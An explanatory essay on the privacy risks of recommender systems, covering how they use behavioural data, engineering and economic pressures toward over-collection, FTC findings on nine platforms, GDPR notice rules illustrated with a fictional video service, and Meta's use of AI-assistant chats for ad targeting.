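# Privacy risks of recommender systems and the pressure to collect too much personal data

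## How recommenders use personal data

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a person by predicting how they will respond to each one. The items may be films, songs, products, news stories or other people, and the response may be a click, a purchase, a like or time spent watching. Streaming services, online shops and social networks use recommenders because their catalogues are too large for anyone to browse. To tailor its predictions to each person, a recommender needs personal data about what they have done, who they are or where they are at that moment. How much data it needs, and what kind, depends a good deal on its design.

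### From an event to a ranked list

The process starts with an event, such as someone watching forty seconds of a clip in a video app and then swiping it away. The app sends a short record of the event to the company's servers. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (Truong, Trenkle and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of a watch event at the streaming service Tubi: the device, the title, the time, and how long the title played. A log can also describe what the service did. *WatchLens* (Kim, 2026) presents a research platform that adds to every event the video's position in the list and the ranking policy that put it there. Researchers want the position because people watch the top video partly due to its placement.

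Engineers then turn events into features, which are the pieces of information given to the predicting model, such as the person's age or the last video they watched. Contextual features describe the person's situation, such as location, device or time of day. *OneMall* (2026), a paper on the shopping recommender of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, sorts features into three groups. User features include the person's latest clicks and purchases, and item features include the product's category tag. Cross features combine the two, such as the person's earlier clicks on products with the same tag as the one being considered. Each time the app shows someone a product, these features and the person's response become one example for the model to learn from.

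When the person next opens the app, the system first narrows the catalogue to a set of candidates. Bekavac and Mayer read the code that the social network X published in 2025 and found that this step gathers about 1,700 posts (*A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026). Luo, Yao and Zhang report that a large Chinese short-video platform narrows billions of videos to several million (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026). The model then scores every candidate, and the phone receives the top 10 to 20.

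A score usually combines several predictions. X (2026) lists fifteen actions in its description of its "For You" feed, from liking a post to reporting it. The model estimates the probability of each action, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

The weights a platform gives to different actions can change which post it ranks first. Bekavac and Mayer report that one analyst found a set of weights in X's 2023 release that counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. If a like is worth 1, post A scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. Post B, with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, scores 0.20 + 0.027 = 0.227, so A ranks first even though the person is twice as likely to like B. Luo and colleagues write that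 the business's goals determine the weights on the Chinese platform. "Better recommendations" are therefore those that produce more of what the company has chosen to count.

Some services adjust the order afterwards. TikTok, for example, replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar, such as two with the same soundtrack.

### Implicit feedback

Such a log contains mostly implicit feedback, which means preferences inferred from behaviour such as clicks and viewing time rather than from ratings a person gives. It is plentiful because people produce it without effort. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for television programmes from viewing habits alone. They point out that once viewers have agreed to the collection of usage data, they don't have to do anything more.

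It is hard to tell what people like from records of what they watch and buy. A television may be on while the viewer sleeps, and a shopper may buy a book as a gift. Someone who never watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

Hu and colleagues dealt with this by separating preference from confidence. Let *r* be how much of a programme a person has watched, where 0.7 means 70% of it and 2 means all of it twice. The model counts the person as liking the programme if *r* is above zero and as not liking it if *r* is zero. Its confidence in either case is 1 + 40*r* (they found that 40 worked well). Someone who watched 70% of a programme gets a confidence of 29, someone who watched it twice gets 81, and someone who never watched it gets 1. The model uses a value for every pairing of person and programme, so even the programmes a person has never watched provide information.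 Because a single viewing proves little, confidence has to build up through repetition, which is one reason people who build recommenders like long histories.

### Three designs and the data each one needs

Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar histories chose. If two TikTok users have engaged with the same two videos, for example, the system may predict that one will also engage with a third video that the other has interacted with. The version by Hu and colleagues gives each viewer a list of numbers, typically 20 to 200, and each programme a list of the same length. It predicts a viewer's preference for a programme by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The computer adjusts the lists until the predictions fit the viewing records, and nobody has to decide what any of the numbers stands for. The only personal data this requires is past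 behaviour, not a name, age or address, but it must come from a great many people because one person's history is useless without others to compare it with.

In feature-based prediction, the model receives a long list of features for each person and item and learns which combinations go with a click or a purchase. LinkedIn ranked its feed this way until recently. Of the three designs, this one can use the widest range of personal data, because almost anything a company stores can become a feature. *Privacy in Recommender Systems*, a survey by Jeckmans, Beye and colleagues, lists location, income, marital status and friendships among the data recommenders have used. Builders can still leave some data out. Netflix says on its help pages that it considers the time of day, preferred languages, devices and viewing time, but not age or gender. This is the company's own account, but it suggests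 that a large commercial service can do without either.

A sequence model takes a person's history as a long ordered list and learns from the order. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that replaced LinkedIn's feature-based ranker. Its input is up to 1,000 of the posts most recently shown to a member, each paired with what the member did in response. These come from a year of data, and to save space the engineers keep only about one in ten of the posts that got no click. The new model uses about 80% fewer features than the old one. In an A/B test, members randomly chosen to get the new model spent 2.10% more time on the feed than the rest.

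However, using fewer features does not necessarily mean using less personal data. A dated list of a thousand posts, with the member's reaction to each, arguably describes that member more closely than many of the summary statistics it replaced. LinkedIn's engineers also kept some other inputs, including measures of a post's popularity, which a member's own history cannot supply, and counts of how often one member had interacted with another. X reports that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from its sequence-based system, but the same document lists components that fetch a user's followed topics, IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and network of mutual follows. The ranking model may not use these data, but X still processes them.

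### Training data and inference data

All of these designs use personal data first as training data, to build the model, and then as inference data, when the system feeds a person's own record to the trained model to produce recommendations. LinkedIn trains its model on a year of members' histories, and engineers update it daily with new interactions. When a member opens the feed, the system appends the candidate posts to that member's history and scores all the posts at once.

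The television recommender can separate training from making recommendations. Once training has fixed the list of numbers for each programme, a single formula computes a viewer's list of numbers from that viewer's own record. A service could in principle train only on volunteers' histories and then recommend programmes to someone outside that group, provided it had some of that person's viewing history. How many people's records must go into training, and for how long, is therefore a separate question from how much of a person's own record must be available when they open the app, and the answers may be quite different.

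In an ordinary service the same event serves both purposes, because a user's response to today's recommendation becomes training data for the next version of the model. Luo and colleagues studied a Chinese platform that wanted to discourage late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed, and switched the boost off for each user after one such video had appeared. During the campaign week, late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75%, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Based partly on the changing mix of videos in people's feeds, they suggest that viewers wanted more celebrity content than the recommender had been showing them, and that it began to show more once their responses to the campaign were fed back into the system.

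### The cold-start problem

All three designs work poorly for new users, who have no history. This is called the cold-start problem. Collaborative filtering has nobody to match a new user with, and a sequence model has an empty sequence. New items cause a similar problem, but new users are the case that matters for privacy because the obvious remedy is to collect other information about them.

Recommenders commonly use age, gender and location. The streaming service Tubi groups its existing devices by whatever device and account details are available, which may include country, device type, age and gender. For each group, it averages the lists of numbers that its model has learned from viewing. It assigns a new device to the nearest group and uses that group's average until the device has its own viewing history. In an A/B test, Truong and colleagues found that this method raised total daily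 viewing time by 0.39% and the share of visits that led to five minutes of viewing from the homepage by 0.43%. The test did not compare groups formed with and without age or gender, so it does not show how much those details contributed to the gains.

LinkedIn has a richer source, the professional profile that members write themselves. Adding a numerical summary of it improved predictions of whether a member would linger on a post by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten recorded actions, Hertel and colleagues report. (The measure is AUC, the chance that the model scores a post the member did linger on above one they did not.)

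Recommender builders have a similar reason to want a new user's contacts. Friends tend to share interests, as Jeckmans and colleagues note, so a newcomer's address book may point to people whose histories the service already holds. Builders can also ask users for extensive personal details. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 278 people, run partly to get past the cold start in an academic experiment on recommending social media creators. It covered age, gender, education, income, race, sexual orientation, parental status and political ideology. Answering a questionnaire as a study participant is very different from filling in a commercial app's sign-up screen, but the technical problem was the same.

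A simpler way to handle new members is to ask them what they like. Netflix asks them to pick a few titles, and anyone who skips the question gets a varied selection of popular ones. Whatever the member then watches supersedes those first choices. The recommender therefore needs cold-start data only briefly, but a date of birth or an address book collected for the first recommendations will stay on file until somebody deletes it.

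### Two rules and an invented example

Two principles in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply directly to these choices. Purpose limitation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Over-collection means gathering or keeping more data than is necessary for the stated purpose.

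Tarn is a fictional video service with one million users. Its builders want the home screen to suggest films and series to each user, and they are considering six kinds of data.

| Kind of data | What a record might contain | What the recommender could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch history | Title, start time, minutes watched | Supply the main input to any of the three designs |
| Ratings | Four stars for a documentary | Learn stated likes and dislikes, from those users who bother to rate |
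| Age and gender | 34, female | Place a new user in a group with similar people |
| Precise location | The phone's position to within a few metres | Adjust suggestions to home, work or travel |
| Contact lists | Names and numbers, including those of people who never joined Tarn | Find a new user's friends and borrow from their histories |
| Messages to the chat assistant | "Something light tonight, my father is in hospital" | Pick out a mood or genre |

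Tarn would hold some of this data even without a recommender, since it cannot resume a half-watched film without storing where the viewer stopped. For each row, Tarn's builders have to decide whether to collect the data and, separately, whether the recommender may use it.

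## Why recommender builders want more data

Tarn's builders will find a reason to say yes to almost every row of that table. Longer and richer records usually make a recommender's predictions slightly better. Companies judge their recommenders by measures that rise with better predictions, and advertisers pay for some of the improvement. Users could ask for more in return for their data, but economists have found that their bargaining position is weak, partly because a platform can learn a good deal about one person from other people's records.

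### Longer histories

In 2026, engineers at several large companies reported that their models made better predictions when given more of each person's history. Guan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*, lengthened the histories used in the Chinese video app Douyin from 500 events to 10,000, and both small and large models got steadily better at predicting whether someone would finish a video. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, also found steady improvement between 200 and 1,600 events in Meta's advertising system, as did Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *LazFormer*, between 512 and 9,216 events at Alibaba's international shopping business.

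At LinkedIn, Hertel and colleagues varied the length of the user history from 32 to 1,024 posts and also tried bigger models. Lengthening the history helped most consistently. They explain that a longer history gives the model more examples to learn from and more information in each one, whereas a bigger model learns from the same information.

*SORT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to improve recommendations at the online shop AliExpress. More training data brought the steepest improvement, followed by longer user histories and then a larger model, and the paper advises other companies to set their priorities in that order. However, the engineers added data in two ways. They pooled records from other parts of the shopping service, and in separate tests they trained the model on the same records two or three times, which requires no new data collection.

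The companies' own engineers wrote all of these papers, and companies are more likely to publish a system that worked. The results are better evidence of what a very large service can achieve than of what a service like Tarn would gain.

### What each extra event adds

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, give enough figures to work out how much each added event helps. They tested a recommender at Meta that stores a compressed summary of how a person related to each item in their history at the time. They added this history to a ranking model's ordinary features, trained the model on three days of data (30 to 50 billion examples) and measured its error on the following day.

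They measure error with normalised entropy, where lower is better. The model's penalty for each prediction grows as it gives a lower probability to what the person actually did. Normalised entropy is the average penalty divided by the average penalty for always guessing the overall rate. The last column below is the extra reduction in error divided by the number of events added.

| Events in the history | Total reduction in error | Events added | Extra reduction | Extra reduction per added event |
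|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.06% | 26 | 0.06% | 0.0023% |
| 76 | 0.10% | 50 | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| 135 | 0.13% | 59 | 0.03% | 0.0005% |
| 240 | 0.17% | 105 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |

An event in the last group adds about a sixth as much as one in the first. The published figures have only two decimal places, so the last two rates are approximate. The gain per event shrinks but stays positive throughout. Wu and colleagues fit a curve to the four results, in which a history of *L* events reduces error by 0.0131 × *L*^0.468. Doubling the history multiplies the reduction by about 1.38, whatever the starting length.

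That curve has no peak. It may not hold beyond the tested range, but if it did, the next 0.03% gain would take about 100 more events and the 0.03% after that about 120. Meta's engineers regard a change of more than 0.03% as statistically significant, so a team that tested each further block of events could keep finding gains at or near that threshold for a long time. The team can measure how much accuracy the next block would add, but to have a reason to stop, somebody has to weigh that gain against the downsides of using more data. Wu and colleagues themselves kept at most the latest 400 events from the past 30 days.

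### When the curve flattens

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Language to Behavior* that when a recommender stops improving with more data, the limit is often in the model. A builder who sees such a plateau may therefore still have reason to collect more. They tested several designs on advertisements in TikTok's shop, using histories of 100 to 16,000 events. A model with the same structure as the language model LLaMA gained almost nothing from longer histories at first. The rest of the system could predict purchases fairly well from other features, so the part that processed the history received little training. Once they trained that part directly, longer histories began to help.

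Their own design kept improving up to 16,000 events. It also kept improving as they added layers, while the LLaMA-style model levelled off after 8 layers and a design called HSTU after 16.

Xiong and colleagues met a similar limit at Meta. When the model knew past items only by their ID numbers, longer histories and extra layers soon stopped helping much. Adding descriptions of the items' content made both much more useful. Although those descriptions are about items rather than people, they made people's histories more valuable to keep. Engineers know that if they delete old records because the current model can't use them, they may regret it after the next redesign.

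However, better design can also replace data, and the same papers contain some evidence of this. The new AliExpress model was trained on three months of records, while the one it replaced was trained on more than a year. In a month-long A/B test, the new model raised orders by an average of 7.47% across four parts of the shop. The engineers changed the model and the data together, so the test can't show how much the older records would have helped, but the shop evidently didn't need them to increase orders.

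Xiong and colleagues compared two models that used about the same amount of computing, one with 1,000 events and three layers, the other with 460 events and six layers. Each reduced the error of the final ranking by 0.07%, so for that system and computing budget, a deeper model made up for losing more than half of the history.

The Douyin result also isn't strong support for histories of 10,000 events. In a one-month A/B test, the new system raised the number of finished videos by 3.35% and time in the app by 0.93%, but the old system already searched histories of that length and passed the most relevant events to its ranking model. The gain came from making better use of the long histories that users in both groups already had on file. Guan and colleagues also found that training on histories averaging 2,500 events was barely better than training on an average of 2,000 (improvements of 0.22%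 and 0.21%), even though the finished model processed up to 10,000.

Recommender builders may not need to keep old events in full detail either. Li and colleagues kept the latest 1,024 events separate and merged older ones in groups of eight. This made predictions only slightly worse and training much faster. Other researchers have deliberately shortened histories to see how much accuracy remains.

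### Targets and advertising income

Small gains in accuracy matter to companies because they judge recommenders by user engagement. Hertel and colleagues name time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares as the key measures for LinkedIn's feed, and their new model raised that volume by 3.52%. Guan and colleagues judged their model by time in the app, finished videos, comments and likes. These papers only document how companies choose between models, but it is fairly safe to infer that the people building the models ask for more data as a result. An engineer whose project succeeds if time spent goes up has good reason to try any feature that might raise it.

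Advertising income is the best documented of these pressures. Xiong and colleagues write that reducing error by just 0.02% measurably affects Meta's revenue. Their full system reduced error by about 0.25% in the company's main advertising model. Conversions, meaning purchases and other actions that advertisers want, rose by 4.3% on Facebook's feed and short videos, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The system used a much larger model as well as longer histories. Chen and colleagues report an 11.93% rise in a revenue-related measure after a week-long test in TikTok's shop, which also came partly from a new model.

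The discussion tends to favor collecting more data because the benefits are easier to measure than the harms. People who want a longer history can test it and estimate its financial value within weeks. Any harm from the extra records will probably fall on users and may come years later, through a leak or an unplanned use, so an A/B test of ordinary length would not detect it.

Cheap storage is a more debatable cause. Xiong and colleagues count the logging and preparation of longer histories as an added cost, and Guan and colleagues estimate that their new system cost 17% more to run than the old one. But these are mostly costs of processing the data, and storing it can cost very little. Each event in Meta's PRISM system takes up 128 bytes, excluding its timestamp. At 400 events per person, the histories of a billion people would take up about 51 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard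 drives. This excludes backups and the original logs, but it suggests that storage costs alone will rarely be a reason to delete data.

Companies may also keep data in case it becomes useful later. They seldom announce this, so the claim is inferred from their incentives, but it is plausible because nobody can collect a history after the fact. The engineers at Douyin could only test 10,000 events because the company had already recorded and kept them. A rival that had kept only the latest 500 would have had to wait for its users to watch thousands more videos.

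Merging data across services has somewhat better support. Wang and colleagues improved predictions in one part of a shopping service by adding records from other parts, each labelled with its source. It is harder to document from engineering papers whether companies combine data from separate products for the same reason, but Meta's use of conversations with its AI assistant to personalise feeds and advertising is a public example. People may think of two products as unrelated even when the company links their use of both.

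At Tarn, all these pressures could appear in one short meeting. An engineer proposes keeping watch histories for five years instead of one, citing a test in which the longer history reduced error by 0.04%. The product manager has a target for viewing hours. Storage will cost almost nothing, and someone points out that the data might help with advertising later. Each point is reasonable, but an observer should worry that nobody has asked which decision the extra four years would improve, or estimated the privacy risk to weigh against the 0.04% reduction.

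### One person's data and everyone else's

In an ordinary market, people who valued their privacy would charge more for their data, and platforms would buy less of it. This limit on data collection works badly when one person's data reveals things about others. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality.

Suppose Ana and Ben have similar tastes. A platform wants to buy their viewing histories and sell what it learns to a shop, which will use it to charge them higher prices. Each would lose €10 if the shop could predict them perfectly. Because their tastes are alike, either person's history alone reveals enough about the other to cost the other €8. The shop would pay €15 for both histories.

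If Ana expects Ben to sell, she will lose €8 whatever she does. Selling her own history costs her only another €2, so she will accept any offer above that, and Ben will reason in the same way. The platform pays them a little over €4 in total and collects €15 from the shop. The sale goes ahead even though Ana and Ben together lose €20, which is more than the information was worth to anyone. If their tastes had been unrelated, each would have demanded €10, and the platform would not have paid €20 for something it could sell for €15.

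The example assumes that Ana and Ben cannot agree to refuse together and that neither benefits from the other's data. The outcome also depends on what each expects the other to do. If Ana thought Ben would refuse, selling would cost her the full €10, so she would turn down €2. But the platform could offer her €10. Ben would then lose €8 whether or not he sold, so he would accept €2, and the platform would still make €3.

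*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) works this out for any number of people. In its model, a single data company pays consumers for information about what they would pay for a product. It sells the information to the producer, who sets prices, and can also share it with other consumers, who use it to judge what the product is worth to them. The company has to compensate each person for how their own disclosure affects them, but not for how other people's disclosures affect them.

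The gap grows as more people join. Suppose a platform estimates a taste shared by all its users by averaging their records, and its squared error with *n* records is 1/*n*. The tenth record reduces the error from 1/9 to 1/10, or by about 0.011. The thousandth reduces it by only about 0.000001. If the platform pays each of its *N* users for what their own record adds, it pays 1/(*N* − 1) in total, which is 0.11 with ten users and 0.001 with a thousand. As users join, the platform's estimate improves and its total payment falls. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why people give up private data for small rewards and why platforms want so much of it.

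Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar studied a related model in which some people care more about privacy than others. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, summarises their finding that platforms acquire too much data because individuals do not consider how much their own data reveals about others. Bergemann and colleagues add that the model's outcome can be efficient or inefficient, depending on the conditions.

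Most platforms give users a free service instead of money in exchange for their data, which Bergemann and colleagues say leaves the basic problem unchanged. It is less clear that the harm in their model applies to recommenders. In the model, sharing data hurts consumers when their tastes are strongly correlated and they already know what they want, because they then learn little from others while the seller learns a lot. Someone facing a catalogue of 20,000 films doesn't know what is in it and may learn a lot from other people's choices, as happens in collaborative filtering. A free video feed also has no prices to raise, so the harm would have to come from something else, such as manipulative advertising or the exposure of a sensitive trait.

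Even under this argument, platforms may not always want to know who people are. When consumers are alike, the data company in the model prefers anonymous data, which lets the producer learn about the market but not set a price for each person. In a version where tastes also differ, the company's policy allows personalised recommendations without personalised prices. The argument gives a reason to expect over-collection but doesn't measure its extent.

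Sun's own paper refines the account by looking at firms that share data they already hold, which can harm or benefit other people. Suppose an insurer can charge a customer €1 or €3, but doesn't know which is the most the customer would pay. Charging €3 earns more on average if the chance that the customer would pay it is above one third. If a shop shares a similar customer's record and the insurer raises its estimate of that chance from 30% to 35%, the price rises from €1 to €3, even though the customer never dealt with the shop. If the record instead lowered the estimate from 38% to 33%, the price would fall from €3 to €1 and the customer would gain.

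In Sun's model, the effect depends on the seller's market power and disappears under perfect competition, where prices do not depend on what sellers believe about their customers. A right of consent also works better in the model than either data minimisation or no rules, because people can block the uses that would hurt them and allow the ones that would help. But this right lets Ben veto the use of Ana's record in setting his price, whereas an ordinary consent notice covers only a person's own data, so the result does not support the consent notices people see now. It also assumes, in effect, that people can tell which uses would hurt them.

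### The case for collecting more

Defenders of heavy data collection reply that users benefit too. People come to a video app or a shop to find things they like, and better predictions reduce the searching they have to do. On this view, the extra orders on AliExpress suggest that shoppers found more of what they wanted. Guan and colleagues found that the least active Douyin users gained the most from the new system, finishing 5.5% more videos, compared with 3.8% more for the most active. The average number of content categories per user also rose by 1.6%, which is slight evidence against the worry that better predictions must narrow what people see.

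Results elsewhere are less favourable. At LinkedIn, the most active members gained most, and Hertel and colleagues found no significant change for new members. Viewing records are also an unreliable guide to what people like, because someone who finishes more videos may be unable to stop watching. Orders are somewhat better evidence, since people have to pay, though a well-timed suggestion can lead people to buy things they later regret.

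The other part of the defence is that personalisation helps small producers. A list of bestsellers will never include a documentary about canal locks, but a recommender with data on who watches such films can show it to the few hundred people who would enjoy it. This argument is sound in principle, and it gives independent film-makers and small shops an interest in personalisation. Whether they benefit depends on what else the recommender uses. The popularity measures that LinkedIn kept, for instance, improved its predictions of whether a member would linger by 2.5%. A model that relies heavily on popularity will tend to favour posts that already have an audience.

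These benefits can justify using some personal data without justifying all of it. An experiment at Alibaba that withheld personal data from the recommender helps show how much users gain from personalisation as a whole, but a decision like Tarn's is about the next block of records. In Meta's figures, the first 26 events produced roughly 35% of the improvement that 240 events did, so better relevance is a strong reason to collect the first data and a weaker one for each addition.

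## Listing what is collected and checking whether users were told

Before Tarn's builders can decide whether to collect more data, they need to know what the company already holds, where it came from and who else has a copy. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked nine large social media and video companies for this information, many could not or would not give a full answer.

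### The FTC's questions to nine companies

In December 2020 the FTC ordered Amazon, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Snap, ByteDance, Discord, Reddit and WhatsApp to describe how they had handled personal data in 2019 and 2020. Its staff published the results in *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024). US law stops the agency from disclosing companies' confidential information, so the staff wrote of "most" or "a few" companies without naming them.

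The companies could count their measures of how people used each service, such as the number of messages sent. They collected between 5 and 135 of these, with an average of 28. They had more trouble listing what they recorded about users, such as language and interests. Companies that gathered all of this information on their own services could generally list it, but those that also received data from outside gave only broad categories or sent spreadsheets with thousands of entries. No company gave a complete list of the outside organisations it shared personal information with, and some said this was impossible.

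All nine companies said they practised data minimisation, but very few had a written policy on it. Some kept data for as long as they had a "business purpose", a promise the staff called illusory because it sets no end date. When users asked for deletion, some companies removed the identifying details and kept the rest.

Companies with recommenders used viewing history, searches, age, gender and location, and a few also used people's address books. Several acknowledged that activity history often influenced recommendations the most, which fits the engineering results from LinkedIn and Meta. With one exception, the companies did not appear to offer a general way to stop their algorithms from using personal data.

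These practices are now six years old, and the FTC relied largely on the companies' own answers. Company lawyers also have reasons to answer a regulator narrowly, so the gaps may partly reflect unwillingness rather than ignorance. According to the staff, some companies "truly appeared to limit their data collection" to what the service needed.

The staff recommended that companies collect less data and that Congress pass a comprehensive privacy law, but staff reports are not binding. In November 2026, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to strengthen protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. Meta had agreed to the $17 billion settlement with the states two months earlier.

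### Tarn's inventory

A small company can avoid the nine companies' difficulty by keeping a list from the start. Suppose a trial version of Tarn already collects all six kinds of data that its builders were considering. They first trace each of the recommender's features back to the data behind it. Then they search the databases and logs for data that no feature uses. They also ask other teams what data they have bought or received, because the nine companies found outside data hardest to list.

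Each item falls into one of four groups: given by the user, observed by the service, bought or received from others, or inferred from other data. The builders record each item's source, how long Tarn keeps it, who receives it and which features use it.

| Item | Group | Source | Kept for | Recipients outside Tarn* | Features that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch history | Observed | Tarn's app | 1 year | None | Latest titles, share of each genre |
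| Ratings | Given | User | Life of the account | None | Average rating by genre |
| Age and gender | Given | Sign-up form | Life of the account | Analytics firm | Group for new users |
| Precise location | Observed | Phone | No limit set | Mapping company | None |
| Contact lists | Given | User's address book | No limit set | None | Films that friends watched |
| Messages to the chat assistant | Given | User | No limit set | Supplier of the language model | Mood of the latest message |
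| IP address and device type | Observed | Internet connection | 90 days | Analytics firm | Country, type of screen |
| Household income band | Bought | Data broker | No limit set | None | None |
| "Has young children" | Inferred | Watch history | No limit set | None | Row of children's titles |

*The company that runs Tarn's servers also stores every item.

The last three rows were not on the builders' original list. The marketing team had bought the income bands, and an engineer had added the guess about children to improve the home screen. That guess has no deletion date, so it would outlast the viewing records that produced it. Precise location also has no deletion date, and no feature uses it.

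Tarn could base its "Kept for" column on the public schedule that an FTC order requires from the alcohol delivery company Drizly. The schedule must give the purpose of collecting each type of information, the business need for keeping it and a set time for deleting it. Tarn should also record when it deletes the copies in its training data, which may otherwise remain after the original log is deleted.

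Some items don't fit into one group. A user gives Tarn an address book, but most of the information in it concerns other people. A user sends a chat message to the assistant but may not know that the recommender reads it too. The FTC's staff counted messages among the information that companies gathered passively. Companies may also avoid some inferences because the answer would be inconvenient. Bedoya, an FTC commissioner, pointed out that companies reported being able to detect a user aged 13 or 14 but not one under 13. US law gives children under 13 extra protection, so a company that detects them takes on extra duties.

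### Checking the list from outside

A journalist or researcher who doubts Tarn's list can start with an access request, which asks a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about the person asking. The GDPR gives people in the EU this right, and all nine companies in the FTC's study also let US users see their data. The researcher might open an account, watch ten cartoons and check whether the file includes the guess about children as well as the ten titles. However, the company decides what goes into the file, and a company that cannot list all its data for a regulator is unlikely to do so for a user. The file may also contain data that the user cannot interpret, such as the lists of numbers that a collaborative filter learns for each viewer.

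Old privacy policies show how a company's description of its data practices has changed. Open Terms Archive tracks such changes in platforms' terms and policies. In Open Forum's *Platform pitfalls*, Fabio Morreale, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, describes research which found that successive policies from Spotify and Tinder listed more and more types of data. Spotify's now include photos, location and voice data. The longer lists suggest that collection has grown, but a company may also lengthen its policy to describe old practices more fully or to claim a right that it never uses.

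App permissions are quicker to check. A phone's operating system requires an app to get permission before it reads the user's contacts or precise location, so Tarn could not collect either from the phone without a visible request. But the request doesn't show what happens to the data afterwards, and Tarn needs no permission to record what people watch in its own app.

A more technical check is to record the phone's network traffic. This shows which companies' servers the app contacts and, if the researcher can get past the encryption, what it sends them. It might expose an app that reports its user's position every minute, or one that records keystrokes, as at least one of the nine companies did. It misses data that never passes through the phone, such as the customer lists that advertisers upload directly to platforms and the files that data brokers deliver to them.

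The permissions check and the traffic check would therefore both miss Tarn's income bands. The privacy policy might cover them with a phrase such as "information from partners", and an access request would reveal them only if Tarn chose to include them. A regulator with the power to compel answers has the best chance of finding them, although the FTC's staff complained of "stonewalling, foot-dragging, and partial responses" even with that power.

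### What GDPR Article 13 requires

Notice means telling people, when their data is obtained, what is collected and why. In the EU, Article 13 of the GDPR requires an organisation that collects data from the person concerned to tell them who it is, why it wants the data, its legal basis for using it, and who will receive it, by name or by category. The organisation must also say how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide, and explain the person's rights, including access, correction and objection.

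The organisation must give people this information when it obtains their data. If it later wants to use the data for another purpose, it must tell them before it starts, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to be informed*. It need not repeat what they already know. If Tarn collected chat messages only to answer questions and now wants to use them to rank films, it must first notify its users again. Notifying them does not by itself make the new use compatible with the original purpose.

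Article 13 doesn't require an itemised list of the data, presumably because the person supplied it. That reasoning suits a sign-up form better than a watch log, whose contents few people could describe. Article 14, which covers data from elsewhere, such as Tarn's income bands, does require the categories of data and their source. Article 13 does require meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, at least when they have legal or similarly serious effects, which choosing the film to put first would rarely have.

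### What people lose without notice

Suppose a Tarn user looks after her niece on Saturdays and plays cartoons for her. Tarn infers that the user has young children and fills her home screen with children's titles. If she knew about the guess, she could correct it, object to it or switch to a separate profile on Saturdays. If Tarn doesn't tell her, she sees only that her recommendations have got worse. Even people who suspect a mistake may have no way to fix it, since the FTC found that very few of the nine companies explicitly let US users correct their data.

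People also decide what to say based on who they think is listening. The user who told Tarn's assistant that her father was in hospital wanted help choosing a film that evening. She might not have mentioned the hospital if she had known it would affect the suggestions on a television she shares with her family. The FTC gives a more serious example, in which an app for finding prescription medicines shares its users' activity with a social media platform to show them advertisements there. Inferred traits increase the risk because they can reveal things the person never told anyone.

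It is less clear how much people mind automatic collection in itself. For *Privacy Concerns in Online Recommender Systems* (2014), Zhang, Wang and Jin asked 385 Amazon customers in the United States to imagine that they had bought a list of products from Amazon. Some rated how concerned they would be if Amazon's recommender used their purchase history, which Amazon records automatically. Others were asked the same about their product ratings, which customers enter themselves. The researchers also told half the participants that they could control how much Amazon accessed. The scale ran from 1 (not concerned at all) to 7 (extremely concerned).

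The researchers expected automatic collection to cause more concern, but found no significant difference. The type of product mattered much more. Average concern was 3.76 for sensitive products, such as HIV tests, and 2.09 for ordinary ones, such as furniture. Offering control reduced concern about a history of ordinary purchases from 2.40 to 1.91, but made no difference to concern about ratings of the same products.

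The experiment is weak evidence that people accept having their data collected without being told. The researchers had told all the participants which data Amazon would use, so the experiment didn't test how people react when they find out later. The participants also never actually had any control. A sentence promising it was enough to reduce their concern, which suggests that a company could reassure its users without giving them much power.

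In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, which the FTC's staff cite, 67% of US adults said they did not understand what companies were doing with their data, and 73% believed they had little or no control over it. The questions covered companies in general, so the answers don't show how people feel about recommenders.

### Meta's use of chatbot conversations

Meta (2025) announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts, videos and advertisements they saw on its platforms. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. More than a billion people were using the assistant every month. Meta began notifying users on 7 October, ten weeks before the change took effect on 16 December, but did not let them refuse it.

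Meta added that it does not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, sexual orientation or politics to show people ads, but the announcement contains no such promise about the feed. Meta also said that conversations with the assistant on WhatsApp will not affect a person's other Meta accounts unless that person has linked WhatsApp to them.

The Star's *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025) reported that the launch would exclude the UK, the European Union and South Korea. Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025), in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*, that users elsewhere could adjust their feeds and advertising preferences but could not keep their conversations out of the system. Roytburg (2025) wrote in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that the only way to avoid the change was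 to stop using the assistant.

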